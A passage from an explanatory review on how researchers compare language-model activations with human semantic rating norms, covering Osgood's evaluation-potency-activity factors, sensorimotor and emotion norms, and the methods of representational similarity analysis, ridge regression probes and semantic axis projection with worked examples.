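# Comparing language-model activations with human semantic ratings

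## The human ratings and the model activations that are compared

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn every word they process into a long list of numbers. Since the 1950s, psychologists have also described words with numbers, by asking people to rate each word on scales such as good–bad or strong–weak and averaging the ratings. Researchers now compare the two sets of numbers to find out to what extent a model, which learns mostly from text, arranges meanings the way people do.

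Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019), in *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, asked people to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience *rainbow* through each of six senses. The average was 4.68 for seeing and 0 for the other five. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, represents the same word as a vector, an ordered list of 5,376 numbers. None of these numbers is labelled with a sense such as "seeing", so researchers can't look up the model's value and compare it with 4.68. Instead, they compare many words at once. Each vector gives a point in a space, much as two numbers give a point on a map, so researchers can measure the distances between words and test whether words that people rate alike are also close together in the model.

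How similar two words are in human ratings depends in part on what people rated. *Perfume* and *skunk* are among the few words for things that people experience more by smell than by any other sense, but they would presumably be far apart on a scale of pleasantness. A rating norm is a published table of average ratings, and each scale in it measures one semantic dimension. The norms that researchers compare with language models differ considerably in which dimensions they cover and why.

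### Osgood's semantic differential

*The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1957) describes the semantic differential, a method for rating what words mean to people. Most people can say roughly what *sophisticated* means, but their explanations are hard to compare and harder to put into numbers. The semantic differential instead asks a series of questions about a word, as in the game of Twenty Questions, such as whether it is hard or soft, pleasant or unpleasant, fast or slow. Each question is a seven-step scale between two opposite adjectives, and the rater ticks one step. For the word FATHER, a tick on the scale from *happy* to *sad* records both the direction and the strength of the rater's judgment.

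Osgood wanted to keep personal theories out of the choice of scales, so he read 40 nouns to about 200 students and had them write down the first adjective that came to mind for each, such as *green* for *tree* or *big* for *house*. Most of the 50 scales came from pairing the most common adjectives with their opposites. Another 100 students then made 1,000 judgments each, rating 20 concepts, including LADY, BOULDER, FEATHER and TORNADO, on all 50 scales.

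Ratings on many of the scales were correlated. For example, students tended to rate the same things as both kind and pleasant. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlated ones, found three that made sense. Each scale has a "loading" on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the scale follows the factor. The first factor was evaluation, on which good–bad loaded at .88. The second was potency, on which large–small, strong–weak and heavy–light each loaded at .62. The third was activity, on which fast–slow loaded at .70 and active–passive at .59. Later writers abbreviate the three as EPA.

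Osgood found that the three EPA factors differed greatly in weight. Evaluation accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in the ratings, potency for under 8 per cent and activity for a little over 6. Evaluation's lead came partly from the choice of scales, since nearly half of the 50 adjectives that students produced most often were words of praise or blame. Osgood acknowledged this imbalance and drew a later set of scales from *Roget's Thesaurus*. Together, the three factors left about half of the variation unexplained, which was partly noise and partly meaning that the factors don't capture.

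Osgood's method required the factors to be uncorrelated with one another. The individual scales did not separate as cleanly. Brave–cowardly, for example, loaded at .66 on evaluation and .44 on potency. In general, good, strong and active tended to go together, which Osgood thought might be cultural. He still found the same main factors when he changed the raters, the concepts and the form of the task. Researchers have since found them in many countries, according to *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), which then turns to a modern American survey of 360 words.

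### Ratings of experience

Osgood's potency factor groups large–small with strong–weak. EPA is too coarse for a researcher who wants to know whether a thing is literally big or has a taste. In *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016) instead reasoned that people learn concepts through perceiving, acting and feeling, so the basic components of meaning should correspond to brain systems that imaging can tell apart. They arrived at about 65 experiential attributes. Fifteen concern vision, including colour, motion and the presence of a face. Others cover sound, touch, taste, smell, movements of the arm or leg, place, duration, cause, social contact, particular emotions and thought.

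The 535 rated words are 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives. In each session, a rater saw one word in a sentence that showed which meaning was intended, then answered one question for each attribute that applied to its part of speech. For nouns, one question was to what degree the rater thought of the thing as "having a characteristic or defining color", from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Some questions made almost no sense, such as to what degree a shoe is an event with a predictable duration, and raters could answer these with "Not Applicable". Binder and colleagues later counted those answers as 0, so a zero in their table can mean either that the attribute is absent or that the question makes no sense for the word.

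These scales also differ from Osgood's, which run between opposites such as heavy and light. For weight, Binder and colleagues asked separately about heavy and light and kept the higher rating, so a feather can score as high as a boulder. The score measures how much weight matters to the concept, but not whether the thing is heavy or light. Texture and temperature work the same way.

Some of the 65 attributes are near duplicates, especially *pleasant* and *happy*. A factor analysis of the nouns and verbs reduced the attributes to 16 factors, which covered 81 per cent of the variation. This need not contradict Osgood's three factors, because the number depends heavily on the questions. A list designed to cover separate brain systems will yield more factors than fifty everyday adjective pairs, many of them evaluative.

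The Lancaster sensorimotor norms rate 39,707 words and two-word terms such as *bus stop*, close to the whole vocabulary of an adult English speaker, on only eleven dimensions. Six are senses: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (sensations inside the body, as in hunger or fear). The other five are parts of the body that people act with: foot and leg, hand and arm, mouth and throat, the rest of the head, and torso. Raters saw the question "To what extent do you experience" followed by the word, and then a scale for each sense ("By smelling", "By tasting" and so on). Separate surveys covered the body parts, with a small picture of a figure showing each part. About 3,500 people took part. *Sensorimotor distance*, a later study that uses the eleven average ratings to measure how far apart any two concepts are, puts the total at 12.3 million individual ratings.

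These scales also measure how strong an experience is, not its quality, so *perfume* and *skunk* get similar ratings. The ratings are very uneven across the senses. Sight is the strongest sense for 74 per cent of the words, and smell for only 216 words, well under 1 per cent. The average rating is 2.90 for sight, 0.39 for smell and 0.32 for taste. Most words are rated near the bottom of the smell and taste scales, and those rated much higher are mostly foods, along with a few things like perfume.

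### Emotion, size and gender

*The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) contains ratings of 5,553 entries by 829 people, collected at the University of Glasgow. Most raters were young, and nearly three quarters were women. Each judged a list of words on nine scales. Three scales concern emotion: valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (how much in control one feels). The others are concreteness, imageability (how easily a word calls up a mental picture), familiarity, the age at which one learned the word, size, and gender association (feminine to masculine). Size includes figurative size, so *castle* and *wealth* both count as big, and *pocket* and *unique* as small. Concreteness and imageability correlate at .91, so not all nine scales are separate dimensions in practice.

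Valence, arousal and dominance derive from Osgood's work. According to *Relations of social cognition with affective states*, Bradley and Lang adopted the idea that three dimensions capture a word's emotional meaning and had people rate English words directly on these three, using drawings of figures (smiling at one end, frowning at the other) instead of adjectives. Kozlowski and colleagues treat these dimensions as similar to EPA. This is fair for valence and evaluation, because pleasant–unpleasant loaded at .82 on Osgood's evaluation factor.

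The other two pairs fit less well. Activity describes the thing, which may be fast or slow, while arousal describes the state of the person thinking of it. Osgood's figures suggest that the two differ, since calm–agitated, the scale nearest to arousal, loaded more heavily on evaluation (.61) than on activity (−.36). Dominance and potency differ even more. A tornado is strong, so it should leave a person feeling little control, and it would then be high on potency but low on dominance.

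Researchers describe dominance in different ways. Scott and colleagues define it as the control that the rater feels. *Is More Always Better for Verbs*, which uses a norm of 13,915 words by Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, defines it as the control that the stimulus exerts, which sounds like the reverse. Yet the dominance ratings in the two norms correlate at .69 on the words they share, so the scales evidently run in the same direction. This correlation is well below the .93 for valence but above the .62 for arousal.

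Dominance ratings also overlap with valence ratings. The two correlate at .68 in the Glasgow data, and *The Madrid Affective Database for Spanish (MADS)* describes the same pattern in earlier work, with people feeling more in control of pleasant things. Osgood's factors were calculated in a way that prevented them from correlating, but his raw scales overlapped too, so the contrast is partly due to method. Even so, a researcher who uses dominance ratings in place of potency is largely measuring valence again.

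### psychNorms and the size of the tables

Researchers can use psychNorms, a collection that Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) put together in *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, to test a model on many dimensions at once. Hussain and colleagues screened 3,056 articles, added selected norms from an older collection and the attributes of Binder and colleagues, and ended with 292 measures in 27 categories, counting each scale separately. Besides ratings of emotion, the senses and morality, the collection includes measures that are not ratings of meaning, such as how often a word occurs in print or how quickly people recognise it.

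The measures in the collection cover between 703 and 79,671 words each, so anyone who uses it has to select among them. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) uses the 58 measures that cover the most words. Ten of these are counts of word frequency and two are ratings of valence. An unweighted average over all 58 therefore gives frequency five times the weight of valence when it is used as one overall score for how well a model captures "psychological" properties of words.

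The original norms compare as follows. The last column matters once context comes in.

| Norm | Words | Scales | Range | Ratings per word | How the word appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osgood, first analysis | 20 | 50 | seven steps | 100 | alone |
| Binder and colleagues | 535 | 65 | 0–6 | about 29 | in a sentence |
| Lynott and colleagues | 39,707 | 11 | 0–5 | 18 for senses, 19 for actions | alone |
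| Scott and colleagues | 5,553 | 9 | 1–9 for emotion, otherwise 1–7 | about 33 | alone, or with a sense in brackets |

### From a word to a vector

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kozlowski and colleagues describe the usual design of a text-generating model as a stack of layers between two tables. The first table, the embedding matrix, holds one vector, called the token embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. The model first looks up the embedding of each token in the text. Each layer in turn then combines the token's vector with information from other tokens in the text and produces a new vector of the same length, which is the token's activation at that layer. The second table converts the last activation into a probability for every possible next token.

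A token's embedding is part of the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. The word *bank* therefore has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about money, but its activations differ because they depend on the surrounding text.

Activations also differ from layer to layer. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, so each token in a sentence has 63 vectors, counting the input. BERT Large, a much smaller and older model, has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. BERT is an encoder, so a token's activation draws on the text on both sides of it. Gemma, like the models behind chatbots, is a decoder, so a token's activation draws only on the token itself and the text before it.

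The human side of the comparison has one row of ratings per word, so the researcher has to get from this abundance of vectors to a single one. Tikhomirova and Wulff set out three ways of doing it. Write *h*(*w*, *c*) for the activation of word *w* in context *c*, at whichever layer the researcher has picked. The vector for the word is then one of these:

- the word alone: *h*(*w*, ∅), where ∅ stands for no context;
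- the word in a template: *h*(*w*, *t*), where *t* is the sentence "What is the meaning of the word …?" with the word filled in;
- an average over sentences: (1/50) × [*h*(*w*, *s*₁) + *h*(*w*, *s*₂) + … + *h*(*w*, *s*₅₀)], where *s*₁ to *s*₅₀ are sentences from the web that contain the word.

A word alone is the simplest input but the least natural, since models learn from running text. In the template, the word comes near the end, so even a decoder has already processed the question when it reaches the word. The average over sentences comes closest to ordinary use but mixes the word's senses, roughly in proportion to how common they are on the web. Fifty sentences was a compromise to limit computation, and in trial runs, further sentences added little. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the choice of input changes the results.

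When a word has several tokens, Tikhomirova and Wulff average the tokens' vectors. In a decoder, this average includes vectors computed from only part of the word. If the tokenizer splits *mandolin* into *mand* and *olin*, for example, the model computes the vector for *mand* without any information from *olin*. Kozlowski and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only single-token words, which excludes 59 of their 360 words. Because tokenizers tend to split rare words, this selection favours common ones.

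In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) instead gave BERT each word without a sentence, because their study included invented words such as *crilollering*, for which no natural sentences exist. They took the vector of the marker that BERT places at the start of every input, which can serve as a summary of the whole input.

Context complicates the human ratings too. The Glasgow norms include 379 ambiguous words, which some people rated alone and others rated with a sense in brackets, as in *ball (sphere)* and *ball (dance)*. Ratings of the bare word often did not match those of any one sense. Scott and colleagues suspect that a rater may even switch senses between scales, thinking of a story when judging how exciting *plot* is but of a piece of land when judging how concrete it is. A bare-word rating may therefore mix several senses, and activations averaged over fifty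 sentences may mix them in different proportions. A closer match is possible in principle with the attribute ratings of Binder and colleagues, who wrote two sentences for each word to fix its sense. A researcher could give the model the same sentences that the raters read.

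## How similarity analysis, regression and axis projection are computed

Researchers usually compare human ratings of words with the model's vectors for those words in one of three ways. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether words with similar ratings also have similar vectors. A regression probe predicts the ratings from the vectors. Axis projection measures how far each word lies along a direction in the model's space, such as the direction from *bad* to *good*. An example with four words shows why these methods can give very different results for the same model.

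Suppose people rate *kitten*, *hero*, *thief* and *army* from −3 to 3 on evaluation and potency. A hypothetical model has three numbers for each word. Two equal the human ratings, and the third measures a property that people did not rate, such as how often the word appears in war reporting.

| Word | Evaluation | Potency | Third number (model only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitten | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| hero | 3 | 2 | 12 |
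| thief | −3 | −1 | 4 |
| army | −1 | 3 | 20 |

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA compares distances between words because the individual ratings and activations do not correspond one to one. The distance between *kitten* and *thief* is a single number, however many numbers describe each word. Neuroscientists use RSA to compare brains with computer models, whose parts do not correspond one to one either.

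The researcher enters the distance between every two words in a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and makes one such table for the ratings and one for the model. Three distances are common. For two words with vectors *x* and *y*, they are:

- Euclidean distance: √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + …], the straight-line distance;
- cosine distance: 1 − (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖), where *x* · *y* stands for *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + … and ‖*x*‖ for the length of *x*;
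- correlation distance: 1 − *r*, where *r* is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of numbers.

Cosine distance depends on the directions of the vectors, not their lengths. Correlation distance is also unaffected by the mean of each vector's values. The example uses Euclidean distance because correlation distance could only be 0 or 2 with two ratings per word.

The two tables need not use the same distance. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses cosine distance for model vectors, but the absolute difference between values for properties with one value per word. People can also supply the distances themselves. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ogg, Bose and colleagues used slider ratings from eight people of how related the words were in every pair from a set of 67.

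An RDM has zeros on its diagonal, and its lower half mirrors its upper half. The researcher therefore keeps only the upper triangle, which has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries for *n* words, or 2,211 for 67 words and 6 for the four words here. Finally, the researcher correlates the two lists of distances, usually with Spearman's correlation, which uses only their rank order.

| Pair | Distance in ratings | Rank | Distance in model | Rank |
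|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitten–hero | 4.00 | 1 | 12.65 | 4 |
| hero–army | 4.12 | 2 | 9.00 | 2 |
| thief–army | 4.47 | 3 | 16.61 | 5 |
| kitten–thief | 6.08 | 4 | 7.28 | 1 |
| kitten–army | 6.40 | 5 | 21.00 | 6 |
| hero–thief | 6.71 | 6 | 10.44 | 3 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is ρ = 1 − 6*S* / [*m*(*m*² − 1)], where *m* is the number of pairs and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between ranks. Here *S* is 9 + 0 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 9 = 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/210, or about 0.09. If the model had only its first two numbers, the two lists of distances would be identical and ρ would be 1. The RSA score can therefore be close to zero even when the model's activations contain both ratings exactly.

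The fall can easily be traced to individual coordinates because a squared Euclidean distance is a sum over coordinates. Over the six pairs, the squared distances total 1,120, of which the third number contributes 944, or 84 per cent, and evaluation only 108. The third number happens to rise with potency in these four words, so evaluation is the main thing the model's distances no longer reflect. *Hero* and *thief*, the furthest apart in the ratings, are only moderately far apart in the model.

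*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks trained to compute features of varying difficulty. Two networks that computed the same hard feature of different inputs were less similar to each other under representational similarity analysis (RSA) than to a network that computed only simple features. This happened because Euclidean distance is sensitive to variance, and the simple features accounted for more of the variance than the hard one.

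*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) recommends rank correlations because there is rarely a reason to expect distances in a model and in people to be proportional. It recommends Kendall's tau-a over Spearman's correlation when a model predicts many equal distances, because Spearman's can then give a crude model a higher score than the true one.

RSA also doesn't detect whether a scale is reversed. If every evaluation number in the imaginary model were reversed, with *thief* at 3 and *kitten* at −3, the distances would stay the same, and so would the correlation. A high RSA score shows that two arrangements have similar shapes, but not that "good" in one corresponds to "good" in the other.

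### Chance and the noise ceiling

Moving *kitten* changes three of the six distances, so distances that share a word are not independent. An ordinary significance test would treat them as independent, so researchers use a permutation test instead. They shuffle the words of one RDM, moving each row together with its column, recompute ρ, and repeat this thousands of times. If *k* of *N* shuffles give a ρ at least as high as the original, then *p* = (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 1). *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* uses 5,000 shuffles, so its *p* cannot fall below 1/5,001.

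Four words have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match would have a *p* of 1/24, or about .04. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 items for this test. With thousands of words, even a very small correlation will pass the test. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variation "a very low bar" for a model, and advise comparing several models with one another and with a noise ceiling.

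The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach, given how far people disagree. Nili and colleagues estimate it from an RDM for each person, first converted to ranks if the measure is Spearman's correlation:

- upper bound: the average correlation between each person's RDM and the mean RDM of everyone;
- lower bound: the average correlation between each person's RDM and the mean RDM of everyone else.

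The upper bound is too high because the mean includes the person it is compared with, and the lower bound is too low because the mean of a limited number of people is noisy. If the best model falls below this range, a better model is possible. If it reaches the range but the range is far below 1, the researcher needs better data.

In most large norms each rater saw only part of the word list, so researchers can't compute a full RDM for each person. They have only an average over many raters, which is less noisy than any one rater's data and needs a different ceiling. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) splits its participants at random into two groups and uses the agreement between the groups as the upper bound. This bound is somewhat too low because each group averages only half the participants, so a very good model could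 in principle exceed it.

For scores on single scales, researchers can adjust the correlation for how well raters agree. *Semantic projection* (2018) did this for older word embeddings, which have one fixed vector per word, on 52 combinations of a category and a feature. The median correlation with human ratings was .47, and the median agreement among raters was .76. Relative to the limit set by rater agreement, the embeddings scored .61. The same raw correlation can therefore indicate a better result on a scale where raters agree less.

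### Regression probes

A regression probe gives each coordinate of the vector its own weight and adds up the results. For a word with vector *x*, the predicted rating is

*ŷ* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₚ*x*ₚ,

where *p* is the number of coordinates and *b* is a constant. In the example, evaluation needs the weights 1, 0 and 0, and potency needs 0, 1 and 0. Both predictions are then perfect. The third number, which ruined the RSA score, gets a weight of zero and does no harm.

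A regression with three weights and a constant would fit any ratings of four words, because it has as many adjustable numbers as there are words. Suppose the evaluation ratings were mistakenly recorded as −3 for *kitten*, −1 for *hero* and 3 for both *thief* and *army*. The formula 1 − 0.92*x*₁ + 0.62*x*₂ − 0.04*x*₃ reproduces these too, apart from rounding. Real models have the same problem on a larger scale. Gemma's 5,376 coordinates per word are enough to fit ratings of 5,000 words exactly, even if the ratings were invented.

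Ridge regression, the method that Tikhomirova and Wulff use, reduces this freedom with a penalty on large weights. It picks the weights that minimise

Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + α(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₚ²),

where *y* is the human rating, the sum runs over the words and α sets the strength of the penalty. A large α pulls all the weights towards zero and the predictions towards the average rating. This is probably why the predicted ratings in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026), which also come from ridge regression, are more tightly bunched than the human ones.

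Partial least squares handles the surplus of coordinates by replacing them with a few weighted combinations, each chosen to have the highest possible covariance with the ratings, and fitting an ordinary regression to those. The researcher sets the number of combinations instead of α. Partial least squares can also predict several scales at once, which is useful for norms with many overlapping attributes.

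With either method, the regression still has to be tested on words it has not seen. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the words into five parts, fits the weights on four and predicts the ratings in the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test set. Tikhomirova and Wulff choose α by a second cross-validation within the training words, so the test words influence neither the weights nor the penalty. They draw 4,000 words at random and repeat the procedure ten times, which gives 50 scores to average for each property, layer and model.

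The score is the out-of-sample *R*²:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

with both sums over the test words and *ȳ* as the average rating. Perfect predictions give 1. Guessing the average for every word gives 0, and anything worse than that gives a negative number, which is impossible for an ordinary regression on the words it was fitted to.

Held-out words are not a complete safeguard, since, as Tikhomirova and Wulff note, earlier researchers found that probes can beat chance even on shuffled labels. They therefore repeat the whole procedure after shuffling the ratings among the words, and report the difference:

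selectivity = *R*² on the real ratings − *R*² on the shuffled ratings.

In their data the shuffled *R*² ran from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting it raised every score. A probe that did no better than guessing the average would have a selectivity of 0.2 if its shuffled counterpart scored −0.2. A selectivity of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean the probe explains a fifth of the variation in the ratings, so the plain *R*² is worth checking too.

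Tikhomirova and Wulff also intend selectivity to guard against probes that succeed through some correlated property, but it can do this only partly. Shuffling the smell ratings breaks their link both with smell and with whether a word names a food. A probe that had learned only whether a word names a food would therefore do well on the real ratings and badly on the shuffled ones, and would be scored as highly selective.

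Regression fits a weight to each coordinate, so it can ignore a coordinate that varies a lot and amplify one that varies little. RSA uses the coordinates unweighted, so each counts in proportion to how much it varies. A good regression score therefore shows that a linear formula can extract the ratings from the vectors, while a good RSA score shows that the rated dimensions account for much of the difference between the words' vectors. Ridge regression is somewhat closer to RSA than ordinary regression is, because it penalizes large weights, and a coordinate that varies little needs a large weight to affect the prediction much.

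Regression and RSA can lead to the same conclusion. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used ridge regression to predict people's brain activity from language-model vectors of picture captions, and RSA to compare the same vectors with judgments of picture similarity. In both analyses, models trained to represent whole texts did better than models trained to predict the next word.

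### Projection onto a semantic axis

Projection takes its weights from antonyms instead of fitting them to ratings. To build an axis for good–bad, Kozlowski and colleagues take ten pairs of antonyms with roughly that contrast, subtract the vector of the negative word from that of the positive word, scale each difference to length 1 and average them:

*d* = (1/10) × Σ (*a*⁺ − *a*⁻) / ‖*a*⁺ − *a*⁻‖.

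The score of a word with vector *w* is the cosine between *w* and the axis *d*, (*w* · *d*) / (‖*w*‖ ‖*d*‖), which ranges from −1 to 1. The researcher then correlates these scores with the human ratings on the matching scale.

Averaging over antonym pairs matters because any two antonyms also differ in ways unrelated to the scale. Suppose that in the imaginary model *good* minus *bad* is (6, 0, 4) and *great* minus *terrible* is (6, 0, −4). Each pair alone gives an axis that tilts along the third dimension, but their average, (6, 0, 0), points exactly along evaluation. The cosines with this axis are 0.83 for *kitten*, 0.24 for *hero*, −0.59 for *thief* and −0.05 for *army*. They correlate with the evaluation ratings at 0.90, although the RSA score was only 0.09.

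The cosines don't match the ratings perfectly. *Kitten* and *hero* have the same rating, but *hero* has a much lower cosine because the cosine divides by the length of the word's vector, and *hero*'s third number makes its vector long. Projection without this division would give 3, 3, −3 and −1, and a correlation of 1 with the ratings.

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) apply the method to activations instead of token embeddings. They put each word, including the antonyms, into four prompts, such as a request to define it, and average the activations over all tokens and then over the prompts. They average the ten differences between antonyms without first scaling them to length 1, so pairs that lie farther apart have more influence on the average.

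Because the axis is built without ratings, projection does not need held-out words, and a high correlation is less likely to arise by accident than with a regression. However, the axis may be a poor one, so a low correlation may mean either that the model lacks the dimension or that the ten antonym pairs failed to capture it. The method also needs opposites, which are easy to find for good–bad, but ten pairs are hard to find for "experienced by smelling".

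### Comparing scales instead of words

An RDM over words is a table of distances between words, but researchers can also compare the scales. People tend to rate soft things as kind, so ratings on soft–hard and kind–cruel correlate. Kozlowski and colleagues computed this correlation for every pair of their 28 scales, which gives 28 × 27/2 = 378 pairs, and then did the same with the model's projections of the same words. RSA over scales is the correlation between these two lists of 378 numbers.

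The number of pairs can be quite small. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five language models rate 766 Chinese words on ten dimensions. They compared the dimensions with one another by cosine distance, which gave 45 pairs, whereas comparing the words would have given 292,995. The models' ratings came from their written answers to prompts, not from their activations.

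RSA over scales can miss errors that RSA over words detects. If a model's scores were shuffled among the words, so that *kitten* got the scores for *army* and so on, the correlations between scales would not change, but an RDM over words would. A match between scales therefore shows that the model associates the same qualities with one another as people do, but it is little evidence that the model scores individual words correctly.

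Correlations between scales also depend on which words the researcher included. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore made two more tables for the model, one from projections of its whole vocabulary and one from the cosines between the axes. The cosines do not depend on which words are rated, but they still depend on the antonyms used to define the axes.

Two further methods summarise how scales are related. Principal component analysis, a relative of Osgood's factor analysis, finds the weighted combination of scales along which the words vary most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If 28 scales were unrelated and varied equally, each component would account for 1/28 of the variation, or 3.6 per cent, so a few components with much larger shares indicate a simpler underlying structure.

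Two data sets may share such a structure even if their components do not match one by one, just as two maps of a city can agree although one has north at the top and the other has east. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted combinations of components, one from each data set, that correlate most strongly with each other, then repeats the search for what is left. Kozlowski and Boutyline use it to compare the first three components of a survey with the first three from a model. Because the weights on both sides are chosen to maximize the correlation, even unrelated data will show some correlation, especially when there are few points. Their analysis has 32 points, one for each scale.

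### Reweighted similarity analysis

Some researchers want to compare distances, as in RSA, without letting a large irrelevant coordinate decide the result. Feature-reweighted RSA gives each coordinate a weight before computing the distance:

*d*²(*x*, *y*) = *v*₁(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + *v*₂(*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + *v*ₚ(*x*ₚ − *y*ₚ)².

The researcher fits the weights *v* so that the model's distances follow the human distances for some words, then tests the weights on other words. In the four-word example, weights of 1, 1 and 0 bring the correlation back up from 0.09 to 1. A more flexible version multiplies the table of vectors *X* by a matrix *W*, which can mix the coordinates as well as stretch them. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) then computes the similarities between items as (*XW*)(*XW*)ᵀ, the dot products of every pair of rows in the transformed table.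 If *W* leaves the coordinates unchanged, these are the model's original similarities.

Another method is to predict the ratings first and then compare distances. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* used ridge regression to predict eleven sensorimotor ratings for each of 2,859 concepts, with each concept's ratings predicted by a regression fitted without that concept. An RDM built from the predicted ratings correlated at .540 with the RDM built from the human ratings. Because this score depends on the fitted regression as well as on RSA, it can't be compared fairly with an RSA result that uses no fitted weights.

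### Which method picks the right model

When researchers compare two models, the one with the higher score is not necessarily more like people. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the methods on simulated data, where they knew which model was correct. In the standard case, they generated 20 features for each of 200 items and computed one response per item from the features, with added noise. The true model had these features, and a rival model had the same features but with new values for five of them. They counted how often each method gave the true model the higher score over 1,000 runs.

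When the response was a weighted sum of the features, regression identified the true model in 94.2 per cent of runs. RSA with correlation distance identified it in 91.6 per cent of runs using Pearson's correlation to compare the two RDMs, and in 85.3 per cent using Spearman's. Only the difference between regression and RSA with Spearman's correlation was statistically significant.

Gao and colleagues also generated responses from the correlation distances between items. They arranged the items along a line that preserved those distances as well as possible, then passed each item's position through an S-shaped curve. RSA with correlation distance and Spearman's correlation was now right in 99.3 per cent of runs, and regression in 95.9 per cent. The test favoured this version of RSA because it used the same distance measure that had generated the responses. RSA with Euclidean distance and Pearson's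 correlation was right in only 83.4 per cent of runs.

Adding 40 irrelevant features to both models lowered the accuracy of regression from 94.2 to 90.0 per cent, but raised that of RSA with correlation distance and Pearson's correlation from 91.6 to 98.5 per cent. The four-word example would suggest the reverse. RSA probably improved because correlation distance discards the average level of each item's features. In this simulation the response was a sum of half of the original features, so their average contained much of the signal. With 60 features, the average reflects mostly irrelevant ones, so discarding it loses less. Irrelevant features that were strongly correlated with one another lowered RSA's accuracy to 76.1 per cent, while regression's accuracy hardly changed.

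The choice of distance also matters with real word data. Gao and colleagues compared two sets of predictors for the time people took to recognise each of 4,026 words: nine measures of word frequency, and nine ratings of valence, arousal and dominance. Frequency is well known to be the better predictor, and every method gave this result when all the words were used. In random samples of 50 words, regression gave this result 99.0 per cent of the time and RSA with Euclidean distance 98.2 per cent, but RSA with correlation distance only 72.8 per cent. Common words score high on all nine frequency measures, and correlation distance removes that overall level.

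These simulations had 20 to 60 features and usually 200 items, whereas language-model activations have thousands of coordinates and require penalised regression, so the percentages will not carry over. The results will probably still depend on how the responses arise, but nobody knows whether human ratings are closer to a weighted sum of a model's coordinates or to something computed from distances.

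Reweighting did not solve the problem either. In simulated brain data with little noise, Gao and colleagues found that fitted weights raised the correlation on new items from .367 to .616 for the true model and from .333 to .585 for the rival, so the gap between them hardly changed. With more noise, reweighted RSA picked the true model in 72.2 per cent of runs, compared with 75.0 per cent for plain RSA.

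Avitan and Golan reached a similar result with 20 vision networks and a *W* fitted to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They generated artificial judgments from one fitted network at a time, refitted all 20 from scratch and checked whether the network that generated the judgments predicted them best. Even with millions of judgments, it did so less than 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance.

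## The view that models reproduce the human evaluation, potency and activity structure

If a language model has learned from text how people judge things as good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive, words should lie along its good–bad axis roughly where people place them. Scales that correlate in human ratings, such as soft and kind, should also correlate in the model. A few dimensions should account for much of the variation on all the scales, and moving a word along one scale inside the model should change the model's answers about that word on related scales. Kozlowski and colleagues report all four results for token embeddings, and Kozlowski and Boutyline report them for activations. These two papers provide most of the evidence for the view.

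### Projection in older word vectors

Axis projection is older than large language models. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) mainly used GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur near one another in about 42 billion words of web text. The overall distance between two vectors can't capture that dolphins and alligators are similar in size but differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so Grand and colleagues built a separate axis for each property. For size, they subtracted each of the vectors for *small*, *little* and *tiny* from each of those for *large*, *big* and *huge*, and averaged the nine differences.

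As in the 2018 version of the study, the median correlation with human ratings over 52 combinations of a category and a property was .47. The best result was .94, for first names rated by gender, and the worst were −.15 for cities by cost and −.12 for professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors. Disagreement among raters explains little of this spread. When Grand and colleagues split the raters into halves, the median correlation between the halves was .94, and adjusting for it raised the median score only to .52. (The 2018 version's adjusted figure was higher because its estimate of agreement was lower.)

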